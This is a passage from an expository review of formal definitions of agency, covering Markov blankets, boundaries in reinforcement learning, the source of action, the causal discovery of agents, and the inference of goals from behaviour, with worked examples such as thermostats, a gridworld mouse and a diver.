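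A later formulation keeps the condition on influence and adds the assumption that no such circulating flows run between the blanket and the states on either side. Biehl and colleagues show that sensory states then can't directly affect internal states, and active states can't directly affect external ones. The states form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, just as the layers of the stone do. Biehl and colleagues doubt that the words "sensory" and "active" still mean much in this case.

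Their most serious criticism concerns the inference that internal states are supposed to perform. The 2013 argument asserts that the internal states encode a probability distribution $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$ over what is outside, and that the system's motion follows the slope of a quantity called free energy:

$$F(s,a,\lambda) = -\ln p^*(s,a,\lambda) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\|\,p^*(\psi \mid s,a,\lambda)\,\big]$$

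The last term measures how far the encoded distribution is from the correct one. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that a suitable $q$ need not exist, even when both blanket conditions hold. If $q$ could also depend on $s$ and $a$, the claim would be true but trivial, because one could define $q$ as the correct distribution. They also find a gap near the end of the argument, which infers that there is no mismatch because the mismatch has zero slope, even though a nonzero mismatch can also have zero slope.

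They cast doubt on the attempt to find agents in a process where nobody has marked them, but they don't claim to have refuted the ideas behind the principle. Their criticisms also don't apply to models that assume an agent from the outset. Defenders of the principle have been refining its equations. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss an ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues had identified in a separate critique. They argue that the critics misread how free energy relates to its minima, and credit the exchange with improving everyone's understanding of the formalism. But even faultless equations would not settle which of the stone's blankets to choose.

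### Patterns extended in space and time

Two years before that critique, Biehl (2018) tried to find boundaries another way in his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. He works with toy universes of variables that change in discrete steps, under laws that are the same practically everywhere. An example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Its best-known pattern, the glider, is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. The same rules apply inside and outside the glider, so whatever sets it apart has to be in the pattern.

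A boundary that encloses a fixed set of variables cannot follow a glider, which soon moves to different cells. Finding the boundary again at each step and matching up the results fails when two gliders collide, and Biehl thinks Friston's blanket has the same problem, at least in its 2013 form. He therefore looks for patterns that extend through time as well as space. Beer, who had also worked on the glider, derived its boundary in 2014 from the way its parts sustain one another, which resembles the 2009 test of mutually dependent processes. According to Biehl, Beer recognised that a general definition would require further decisions, such as how to treat patterns in which the mutual support lapses briefly.

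Biehl's own criterion is that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. To measure this, take a pattern $x$ and a way $\pi$ of dividing it into parts $x_b$, and calculate

$$\mathrm{SLI}_\pi(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}$$

which he calls specific local integration. It is positive if the whole pattern is more probable than it would be if its parts occurred independently. The pattern counts as an entity if the value is positive for every possible way of dividing it.

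Suppose A and B each occur with probability 0.5, and occur together with probability 0.4. Independent events would occur together with probability 0.25, so the ratio is 1.6, its logarithm is positive, and A and B together form an entity. Now add C, an unrelated event that also has probability 0.5. All three occur together with probability 0.2, which is again 1.6 times what independence would give (0.125). But if we divide the pattern into AB and C, the ratio is 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the three together are not an entity. In the same way, a glider plus an unrelated live cell on the other side of the grid would not count as an entity.

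Biehl motivates the measure by pointing out that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. Someone who sees the front half of a cat can be fairly sure that the back half is attached. He acknowledges that soap bubbles have this property too, so being an entity isn't enough for agency. He takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He formally defines action and perception for any set of entities, but doesn't formally define pursuing goals.

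This measure comes closer than a blanket does to finding a boundary that, like a coastline, doesn't depend on an observer, because it rejects arbitrary collections without anyone having to judge whether they are useful. An observer still has to supply the variables and their probabilities, and a different choice could produce different entities. The method also requires a lot of computation, since a pattern of only ten parts can be divided in about 116,000 ways. Biehl, whose worked examples have two variables, considers it infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

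### One learning program, several boundaries

The boundary between an agent and its environment can be hard to draw even in software, where a programmer has written down everything. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A program that plays a video game seems to fit such a model, since it receives screens from the game and sends back moves. A robot vacuum cleaner fits less well, because it is itself an object in the room it cleans.

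*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that even the game-playing program has several possible boundaries. Programs that learn to play old Atari games commonly shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network, which estimates how much reward each move will lead to. Without changing the code, we can treat the shrinking either as the agent's first step, so that the agent observes full-sized images, or as the environment's last step, so that the agent observes small ones.

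The choice of boundary affects the theory because reinforcement learning researchers define many central quantities in terms of the agent's situation. For example, the optimal value of a move is the reward an agent can expect if it makes that move in a given situation and then plays as well as possible. Shrinking the image may make two situations look the same, and a move then has a single value for both instead of one for each.

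Jiang's smallest example has one action, which earns 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. Each situation occurs half the time, and the learner, which can't tell them apart, predicts 0.5 for both. This prediction is always wrong if A and B count as different situations. But if the environment includes whatever hides the difference, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and the prediction is exactly right. A standard type of theorem then guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5. With two situations, it guarantees only −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. The learner earns 0.5 on average under either description.

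Moving the boundary can also change the optimal policy. To simplify another of Jiang's examples, suppose that a game ends in one of two rooms and the player wins by naming the room correctly. Going left leads to room A 90% of the time, and going right leads there 60% of the time. A player who can see the room always wins, whichever way she goes, but one who can't should go left and say "A". Now suppose a learning program's first step erases the difference between the rooms. If that step counts as part of the agent, the environment still shows which room it is, so an optimal policy for that environment may go right. If the step counts as part of the environment, going right is a mistake. Jiang adds that demonstrations by an expert who can see more than the learner may therefore teach the learner nothing.

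The most extreme boundary leaves the agent facing the inner workings of the game, including its random number generator. If the numbers $\sigma$ that the generator will produce count as part of the situation, nothing in the game is random any more, because a fixed function determines each new state $s'$ from the old state $s$, the action $a$ and those numbers:

$$s' = T(s, a, \sigma)$$

An optimal policy is then one for a player who knows every roll of the dice in advance. This standard is mathematically valid, but no actual learner can be expected to meet it, because none can see $\sigma$.

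Abel and colleagues cite Jiang to support their claim that key quantities of an agent can change with its boundary. The claim holds for the optimal policy, the values of moves and the Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent a learner's value estimates are from one step to the next. But these are standards theorists use to judge the program. Jiang emphasises that many learning algorithms behave the same way wherever one draws the boundary, and that a fixed policy earns the same average reward from the start of the game. He also proves performance guarantees for one widely studied algorithm without relying on any particular boundary. His examples are therefore good evidence that the standard for doing well depends on the boundary, but no evidence that the program's behaviour does.

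Even a lot of data may not settle which description is correct. Suppose a log records a long series of situations, none of them repeated, each followed by a 1 or a 0. Something like a coin toss might decide each outcome, or a hidden table, itself filled in at random, might have fixed the outcome for each situation beforehand. The log looks the same in both cases. Jiang uses this to prove his Proposition 10, that no algorithm can reliably tell from a finite sample of such data whether the learner's candidate predictions include the correct one.

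Someone could find out whether an outcome was fixed by returning to an earlier situation and trying again. But what counts as the same situation again depends on where the boundary is drawn. Restoring the computer's whole memory also restores the state of its random number generator, but replaying the same moves until the same screens appear might not.

### A person holding a stick

As with programs, a person's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which they take from a 1967 recollection of him. Depending on the activity, the stick can be part of what the person acts and observes with. Someone crossing a dark room uses the stick to feel the floor, while someone checking it for rot is observing the stick itself. Abel and colleagues report that Anna Harutyunyan, in her 2020 essay *What is an agent?*,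 notes that we might plausibly draw the boundary with the stick inside or outside.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had made a similar case about thinking in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argue that if a man with a failing memory always carries a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on their memory, the notebook is part of his mind. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, adds that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. The stick fits this description quite well, since a beginner has to attend to the stick itself and can attend to the floor only with practice.

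The tests give different answers about where this person ends. The 2009 test of mutually dependent processes excludes the stick for the same reason it excludes a smartphone. One Markov blanket lies at the surface of her hand and another takes in the stick. There may well be a third halfway along the stick, since a knock at the tip reaches her hand only through the wood in between. On Biehl's measure, the answer probably depends on the period considered. While she is walking, the position of her hand makes some positions of the stick far more probable than others, which favours counting them together. Over a week in which the stick mostly stands in the hall, the connection is much weaker.

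Some boundaries are more useful than others. A boundary halfway along the stick serves no purpose, but the person is an agent whether the boundary includes the whole stick or none of it. Choosing between these two affects which events count as her actions and which count as the effects of those actions. She touches the floor if the stick is part of her, and if it isn't, she moves an object that touches the floor. The difference is larger for a thermostat, which heats the room if its boundary includes the heater and otherwise only sends a signal.

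## Source of action: what makes a movement the agent's own

An observer can use a boundary to identify which movements belong to a system, but not which of them the system produces. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves, but nobody thinks the wall did anything. Abel and colleagues use this example for their second property, the source of action. Borrowing a phrase from a 2023 report by Philip Ball, they ask whether a system is "pushed around by its environment" or does the pushing itself. The energy that brings the wall down comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flapping its wings moves itself.

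It is clearer that the crane operator is the source of the wall's demolition than why he is. He supplies almost none of the energy in the swing, because the crane's engine lifts the ball and gravity brings it down. If he is still the source, something other than energy makes him so. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues considered and rejected accounts based on energy and on statistics before settling on a third.

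### Energy and the gliding bird

On the energy account, a system is the source of an action if it gathers and manages the energy for it. The 2009 paper attributes this idea to Kauffman and to Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno. A cell, for example, links reactions that release energy to reactions that need it. This lets the cell do work, such as pumping ions, that helps sustain those reactions. Passive osmosis involves no such work, so the account correctly excludes it.

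The account has trouble with a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which moves its wings only slightly, yet the bird is flying towards a target and seems to be acting. One could say that the wing movements cause the flight because of what they control, but that is a different account from one based on how much energy they contribute. A thermostat raises the same problem. The heater's power comes from the mains, so an account based on energy would treat the power station, more than the thermostat, as the source of the room's warming.

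### Prediction and the diver

On the statistical account, a system is the agent in an interaction if changes in the mechanism behind its behaviour come before changes outside the system and predict them. Researchers have several measures for this, most of which estimate how much one series of observations reveals about another.

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that such measures typically assume that the data's statistical properties stay constant and that effects are roughly proportional to their causes. Many interactions between an organism and its surroundings meet neither assumption. For their main objection, they compare someone who dives off a cliff into the sea with someone who falls. Gravity, wind and air friction determine both paths for nearly the whole descent. The two events differ only for a split second at the edge, and that difference is probably too small for a statistical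 measure to detect.

They allow one exception, that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference. This weakens the objection by making it about a shortage of data rather than about what an action is. A defender of the account could reply that the split second at the edge is the right moment to examine.

A more basic difficulty is that one thing can predict another without causing it. The reading on a barometer falls before a storm and predicts it quite well, but doesn't bring it about. A longer record of barometers and storms would not show whether one causes the other. To find out, someone would have to push the needle down by hand and see whether the weather changed.

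### Modulating the interaction

The third account is weaker than either of these, since it doesn't require the agent to be the main cause of what happens. The agent only has to change the conditions under which it and its environment influence each other. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \subseteq Q$$

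$S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ is the state of the environment. In the first equation, the rule $F$ gives the rate at which $S$ changes, depending on both states. In the second, the rule $G$ likewise gives the rate at which $E$ changes. The equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment influence each other. $Q$ stands for all the conditions that shape the two rules, including constraints inside the agent and inside the environment.

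The asymmetry is in the third equation, where $p$ is the part of $Q$ that the agent can alter at the time and $\Delta p$ is the alteration. The rule $H$ derives $\Delta p$ from the agent's own state. The alteration happens during the interval $T$, since an agent doesn't alter the conditions all the time.

Before the diver jumps, the ground holds her up. Her muscle movements, which are changes in $S$, take her off the ground. This change is $\Delta p$, and from then on the first two equations describe a body in free fall. She can't alter gravity, which belongs to $Q$ but not to $p$. The same movements in the middle of a field would only have made her hop forward, so what she does depends on $Q$ as well as on her muscles. If the edge crumbles under somebody else, he also loses the support of the ground, but the change comes from $E$, so the third equation doesn't describe his fall.

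The account also works for the gliding bird, because tilting its wings slightly changes how the wind acts on it. An agent does not have to be in constant control. In the extreme case, it might only be able to break off an interaction. The environment can also change the conditions, but typically by accident, whereas an agent does so systematically and repeatedly.

Someone who stumbles over the edge is a harder case, because her own legs carry her off the ground and so the change comes from $S$, but she hasn't dived. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an action must also aim at some outcome, but they leave this to the normativity condition, the condition that a Parkinson's tremor fails. A person can therefore be the source of a movement in their sense without doing something in the ordinary sense.

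In their conclusion they concede a more serious problem. Whether a model shows an agent altering a parameter, or just two variables influencing each other, is often up to the modeller. The thermostat is a good example. Let $\theta$ be the temperature of the room and $\theta_{\text{out}}$ the temperature outdoors, and let $h$ be 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Then, roughly,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = k(\theta_{\text{out}} - \theta) + ch$$

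where $k$ measures how quickly heat leaks out and $c$ how quickly the heater supplies it. If $h$ is one of the conditions in $Q$, the thermostat alters a condition whenever it switches the heater, and it meets the requirement. But a second modeller could include $h$ in the thermostat's state $S$. The room then influences $h$ and $h$ influences the room, the first two equations cover everything, and nothing is left for the third. A third modeller could treat the position of the metal strip inside the thermostat as the parameter, in which case the room modulates the thermostat.

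The 2009 paper offers a partial defence, which is that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, can't be rewritten as ordinary variables in a way that restores the symmetry. This may answer the objection for the diver, but not for the thermostat, whose heater setting is easy to rewrite. Barandiaran and his co-authors say they would like a principled criterion. They mention the possibility of comparing the complexity of the mechanism that generates the behaviour with that of the coupling, but think it more likely that the answer has to involve norms.

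### A test by intervention

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) replace the modeller's judgement with an experiment. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this test, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it wouldn't be any larger if the pipe were wider. The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons.

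The proposal handles the cliff example well, without requiring anyone to measure energy or collect a large sample of dives. If the sea had drained away and both people knew it, the diver would not jump, but the person who lost his footing would still fall.

Kenton and colleagues make this precise with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from one variable to another if setting the first from outside would change the second while everything else stayed fixed. Setting a variable from outside, such as by pushing down the barometer's needle, is called an intervention.

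Their main illustration is a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. It has three squares in a row, with a mouse in the middle one. The mouse chooses to go left or right, which is the variable $D$. The floor is icy, so its new position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

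$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. It should therefore go right. If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but $p$ falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slip to the right.

You can't tell from a log of the mouse going right whether it goes right to get the cheese. So Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the model, with one mechanism variable for each original variable. The mechanism of $X$, written $\tilde{X}$, is the slipperiness $p$. Likewise, $\tilde{U}$ is the cheese probability $q$, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy.

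Interventions on the two layers are different experiments. Lifting the mouse into the right-hand square changes $X$ once and leaves the mouse's policy unchanged. Changing the ice for all future trials is an intervention on $\tilde{X}$, and the mouse can learn about it from experience. The experimenter waits until the learning has settled, then works out the new policy from many trials.

If the policy has changed, the model gets an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. Much work on causality assumes no such arrows between mechanisms. For instance, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. An agent breaks this assumption because its policy depends on how other parts of the world work.

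An arrow into $\tilde{D}$ is not enough by itself, so two further checks are needed, each of which cuts a link in the model. The first separates what the mouse wants from what is only a means to it. If the chance of finding cheese is the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the slipperiness of the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse still responds to $\tilde{U}$ when the experimenter cuts the links leading out of $U$, because there are none to cut.

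The second check is whether the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about. If the mouse's position no longer depended on its choice, an agent would have nothing to gain by responding to where the cheese is, and the response should disappear, provided that the mouse doesn't switch arbitrarily between equally good options. A weathercock, in contrast, would follow the wind even if nothing depended on which way it pointed. When an arrow between mechanisms passes both checks, the variable whose mechanism responds is a decision, and the variable it responds to is a utility.

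Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always respond optimally to an intervention and that the experimenter can impose any relation between a variable and its causes. Few real mice would meet the first, and few laboratories could meet the second. The proof also starts from a model that already contains agents and shows that the procedure recovers them, so it can't show that the definition is right.

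### The thermostat and its designers

Now suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that the signal "on" makes it cool the room. When the temperature falls below 19°C, the thermostat still sends "on". The room gets colder, so the signal stays on. The thermostat's output has followed its readings, but its policy hasn't changed, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

If the designers had known about the change, they would probably have given the thermostat the opposite rule. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it would therefore have had a different policy, so it counts as an agent. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training ends, because its policy is usually frozen. The training process, however, is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.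 Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, went further in the comments on zac_kenton's (2022) summary of the same name. He said that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers and a spinal reflex from evolution. He contrasted them with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without having to evolve again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

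By this standard, a bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient by a fixed rule is no more an agent than the thermostat, since it would keep climbing if the sugar became poisonous. The bacterium in the 2009 table may do better, because its metabolism regulates its swimming, so it could swim differently if the food stopped sustaining it. The two definitions come from very different traditions, but both require more than a fixed rule.

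The larger system is an odd sort of agent, though. A critical comment on *Discovering Agents* points out that most readers think of agents as physical systems, not as systems combined with the process of their creation. The larger system also has no obvious boundary, since it includes engineers who may have finished their work before anyone built the room. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants the same thing to have both a boundary and goals, because the thermostat on the wall better fits the first property and the larger system better fits the second.

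### How the result depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues warn that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables are in the model. Their example is a thermometer. A blueprint determines how the thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. Three modellers who leave out different variables get three results:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
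|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The first modeller finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. The second, who left out the blueprint, finds that the thermometer would be different. The third finds that the designer chose the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer. None of them has made a mistake. In general, if a model leaves out the real decision, the procedure labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. If a model leaves out the real utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect the utility as utilities.

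The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. One common design for a learning program has a "critic", which is trained to predict accurately the reward each action will bring, and an "actor", which uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different utilities, but a coarser model contains only one. The procedure can also merge agents that should be separate. When a person and a robot share a single utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is an error.

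Abel and colleagues conclude from this work that, in some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another shows that there is none. The thermometer example doesn't support this, because all three models contain a decision and a utility. Kenton and colleagues say only that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers an agent. In the online discussion, zac_kenton expected that a coarser choice of variables would still show at least one agent, though not necessarily the same number, but said he had no results on this.

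*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which was inspired by the 2022 paper, has better evidence for the stronger conclusion. It describes two versions of the mouse example, one with mechanism variables and one without. The procedure finds an agent only in the first, although the two are essentially the same causal model. The modeller still has to decide to include the mechanisms, even if one replies that the second version leaves out the very experiment that reveals the mouse's agency, so failing to find an agent there is no evidence that none exists.

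Mechanisms are harder to identify in a physical system than in a gridworld. In the same online discussion, Ryan Carey objected that the paper gives no procedure for dividing a physical system into mechanisms and ordinary variables. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

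Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural division, and cited an example in the paper's appendix. A learner repeatedly chooses between options that give different rewards, and its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If a modeller leaves out the first round's choice and reward and merges the two rounds, this dependence becomes an arrow from the mechanism behind the rewards to the learner's policy. The modeller needs to know only the variables of the repeated situation. This is a good answer for situations that recur, but an ant may fight to save a queen only once in its life.

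Even for a person, whether the policy has changed depends on how the modeller divides the policy from what lies outside it. A policy takes in everything observed so far, so a person who hears that the ice now reverses her steps has made another observation. She turns the other way, but she may be following the same policy as before, just as a thermostat does when the room cools. To say that her policy has changed, the modeller has to define it more narrowly, as what she does on the ice, and treat the news as something outside it. She still differs from the thermostat, because no series of temperature readings would lead it to reverse its rule.

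### Adaptation within the test

Abel and colleagues cite the causal test in support of their second property, but say that it captures this property only roughly. The test also requires a form of adaptation, their fourth property, because a system passes only if it changes what it does when the effects of its actions change. The procedure identifies a utility as well, so it also tests for a goal. A tremor meets the 2009 condition of interactional asymmetry but fails the causal test, because it would continue whatever its effects were.

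If the causal test decides whether a system is the source of its action, also requiring adaptivity can hardly exclude any more systems. A system can't revise its policy in response to new effects unless it receives information about them, so the outputs of any system that passes the test must depend on its inputs over some period. Such dependence isn't enough to pass, because a thermostat's output depends on its input and the thermostat fails the test. Making the two properties independent requires a weaker test for the source of action. Modulation is one, but the modeller has to decide whether the heater's setting is a parameter or a variable.

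## Goals: when a system is pursuing something

If a system has goals whenever an observer can describe it as having them, then everything with outputs has goals, and requiring an agent to have goals excludes nothing. Abel and colleagues make this point with a broken thermostat that has one fixed output. If that output is always "on", an observer who doesn't know the thermostat is broken could say that it wants a hot room. Abel and colleagues add that a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

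Some researchers exclude such cases by requiring that the goal belong to the system rather than to whoever describes it. Others accept that a goal is a description but require the description to predict what the system does.

### Goals of the system's own

Barandiaran and colleagues call it regulation when an agent modulates its interaction with the environment to satisfy a norm, and only regulation can fail. A bacterium that swims away from food has failed to satisfy a norm, even though it obeys every law of physics. If a planet turns up in an unexpected place, the planet hasn't failed, because the error must be in the astronomer's calculation or in the law of gravity. They conclude that nobody could deduce a system's norms from universal laws alone.

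An astronomer might be disappointed by a planet's position, or a householder by a cold room. Barandiaran and colleagues don't count such judgements, whether practical, ethical or artistic, because they belong to the observer. In their view, a goal requires a norm of the system's own, such as a living thing's need to keep itself going. A thermostat therefore has no goal, whether it is stuck or working.

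An older account gives more support to the view that a working thermostat pursues a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct behaviour that would otherwise miss it. Their example was a torpedo that steers by signals from its target. They did not consider a clock's behaviour purposeful because, although a clock has a use, it does not move towards a final condition.

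By this test, a working thermostat has a purpose and a stuck one doesn't, because only the working one corrects its output when the room gets too warm. We can apply the test without knowing who set the dial. But it has trouble with goals whose object is missing. When a person searches a drawer for matches that aren't there, no signal from the matches guides the search. It's also unclear why a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl whenever someone pushes it doesn't have the purpose of being there.

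McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a long disagreement about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents, and suggest that current disputes about language models resemble it. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske were among those who held that such machines at most behave as if they were agents.

### Whether a designer's goal can become the machine's

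Coming from somebody else can't be enough to disqualify a goal. People get many of their norms from their parents or their profession, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept such norms once the individual has internalised them. They add that success or failure affects the individual, for example by changing their standing in society.

A thermostat has arguably internalised its target, since its dial stores the target temperature and that setting determines when it switches. It can also miss the target, but it is no worse off if the room freezes. By contrast, a surgeon whose patients keep dying may lose her job and stop thinking of herself as a surgeon.

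A program that is still learning by trial and error is harder to exclude. Its designer wrote the reward function, but each success or failure changes the program and how it later behaves. If any effect on a system is enough to make a goal its own, the designer's goal has become the program's, at least until training stops. Barandiaran and colleagues reject systems that optimise an externally fixed function, so they presumably mean an effect on whether the system continues to exist as the individual it is. This would exclude the program, since training alters it without threatening its existence. But it would also make the criterion stricter for people than it first appeared, because someone can conscientiously follow a rule of etiquette even though who they are doesn't depend on it.

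### The intentional stance

Dennett's approach avoids the question of ownership. He distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, while taking the design stance means predicting from what it was built to do. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and predicting that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. For Dennett, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well.

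*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the idea to three of his examples. Newton's laws predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

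On this view, AlphaGo counts as having the goal of winning even though its designers had that goal for it first. The drawback is that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who could calculate with the whole list of numbers as easily as other people use the word "win" would gain little from the intentional stance.

### Too many goals fit

Useful prediction requires choosing one goal from the many that fit a system's behaviour, and the behaviour alone doesn't determine which one. For example, a reward function that gives 0 for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Abel and colleagues trace this result to Russell (1998) and to Ng and Russell (2000), who were studying inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

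McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that every system has a permissible attribution of beliefs and goals, though it may be a trivial one. An attribution consists of an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes, and a success signal within that environment, which represents what it wants. It is permissible if the system's policy gives the system the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. If the policy is deterministic (involves no chance), at least one attribution makes it the only optimal policy. For instance, we could attribute to the stuck thermostat the belief that a single "off" would make success impossible from then on. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

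Watching the system for longer doesn't rule out the silly attributions. McGregor and colleagues show that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible later. The update follows the ordinary rules of probability, with the added assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet. Similarly, someone who posts a second copy of a letter in case the first is lost should plan for the case in which it was lost, because the second copy matters only then.

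They concede that their framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better, and they doubt that a belief like the stuck thermostat's would ever help explain a real agent.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails for people, who often don't do what would get them what they want. To explain a person's behaviour, an observer needs both a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits a policy $\pi$ if

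$$p(R) = \pi$$

Take a woman who heats her house with the windows open. She may want to be warm and be careless about it, or she may want to waste energy and be very good at it. In fact any reward function fits her, given a suitable planner. Three ways of explaining her behaviour are always available:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces exactly this behaviour whatever the reward.
- Her reward is 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
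- Her reward is −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are useless, but they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits gives the policy in one easy step, applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three useless pairs can be built from the policy in a few easy steps, so none is much more complex than the policy. Simplicity also can't be used to tell a sensible pair from its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and always plans to get what she doesn't want, because reversing both signs takes hardly any extra code.

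They argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones because it has to specify how and when a person is irrational. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present the claim about complexity as a conjecture, without a proof. The results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name.

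The argument is stronger for people than for thermostats. A thermostat's policy is so short that "it wants 20 degrees and acts competently" is about as simple as the useless explanations, although simplicity still doesn't rule out the opposite explanation, that it wants to avoid 20 degrees and consistently acts against that goal. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational. Since people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, they must already share some of these assumptions.

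### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues make such an assumption when they turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Before seeing any behaviour, they give the two kinds of description equal odds. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions, then

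$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test case is a triangle moving around a gridworld that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, while described as an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under one of these descriptions, so a lower score means a better prediction. A difference of 1 means that the path is about 2.7 times as probable under the description with the lower score.

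| Path of the triangle | Score as device | Score as agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The third row is encouraging because an agent can be recognised even if it is inefficient. The result in the fourth row depends on which goals were listed. "Avoid walls" wasn't one of them, so the triangle could only have counted as an agent by heading for a balloon. In the last row, neither description predicts well, and "device" gets a probability of 92% mainly because there is no third option.

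Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Its device score was 64.5. Its agent score was 30.3 if the calculation allowed agents to change goals and 92.1 if it didn't, so whether the path was classified as an agent's or a device's depended on what the observer thought agents might do. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

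### Two thermostats and two goals

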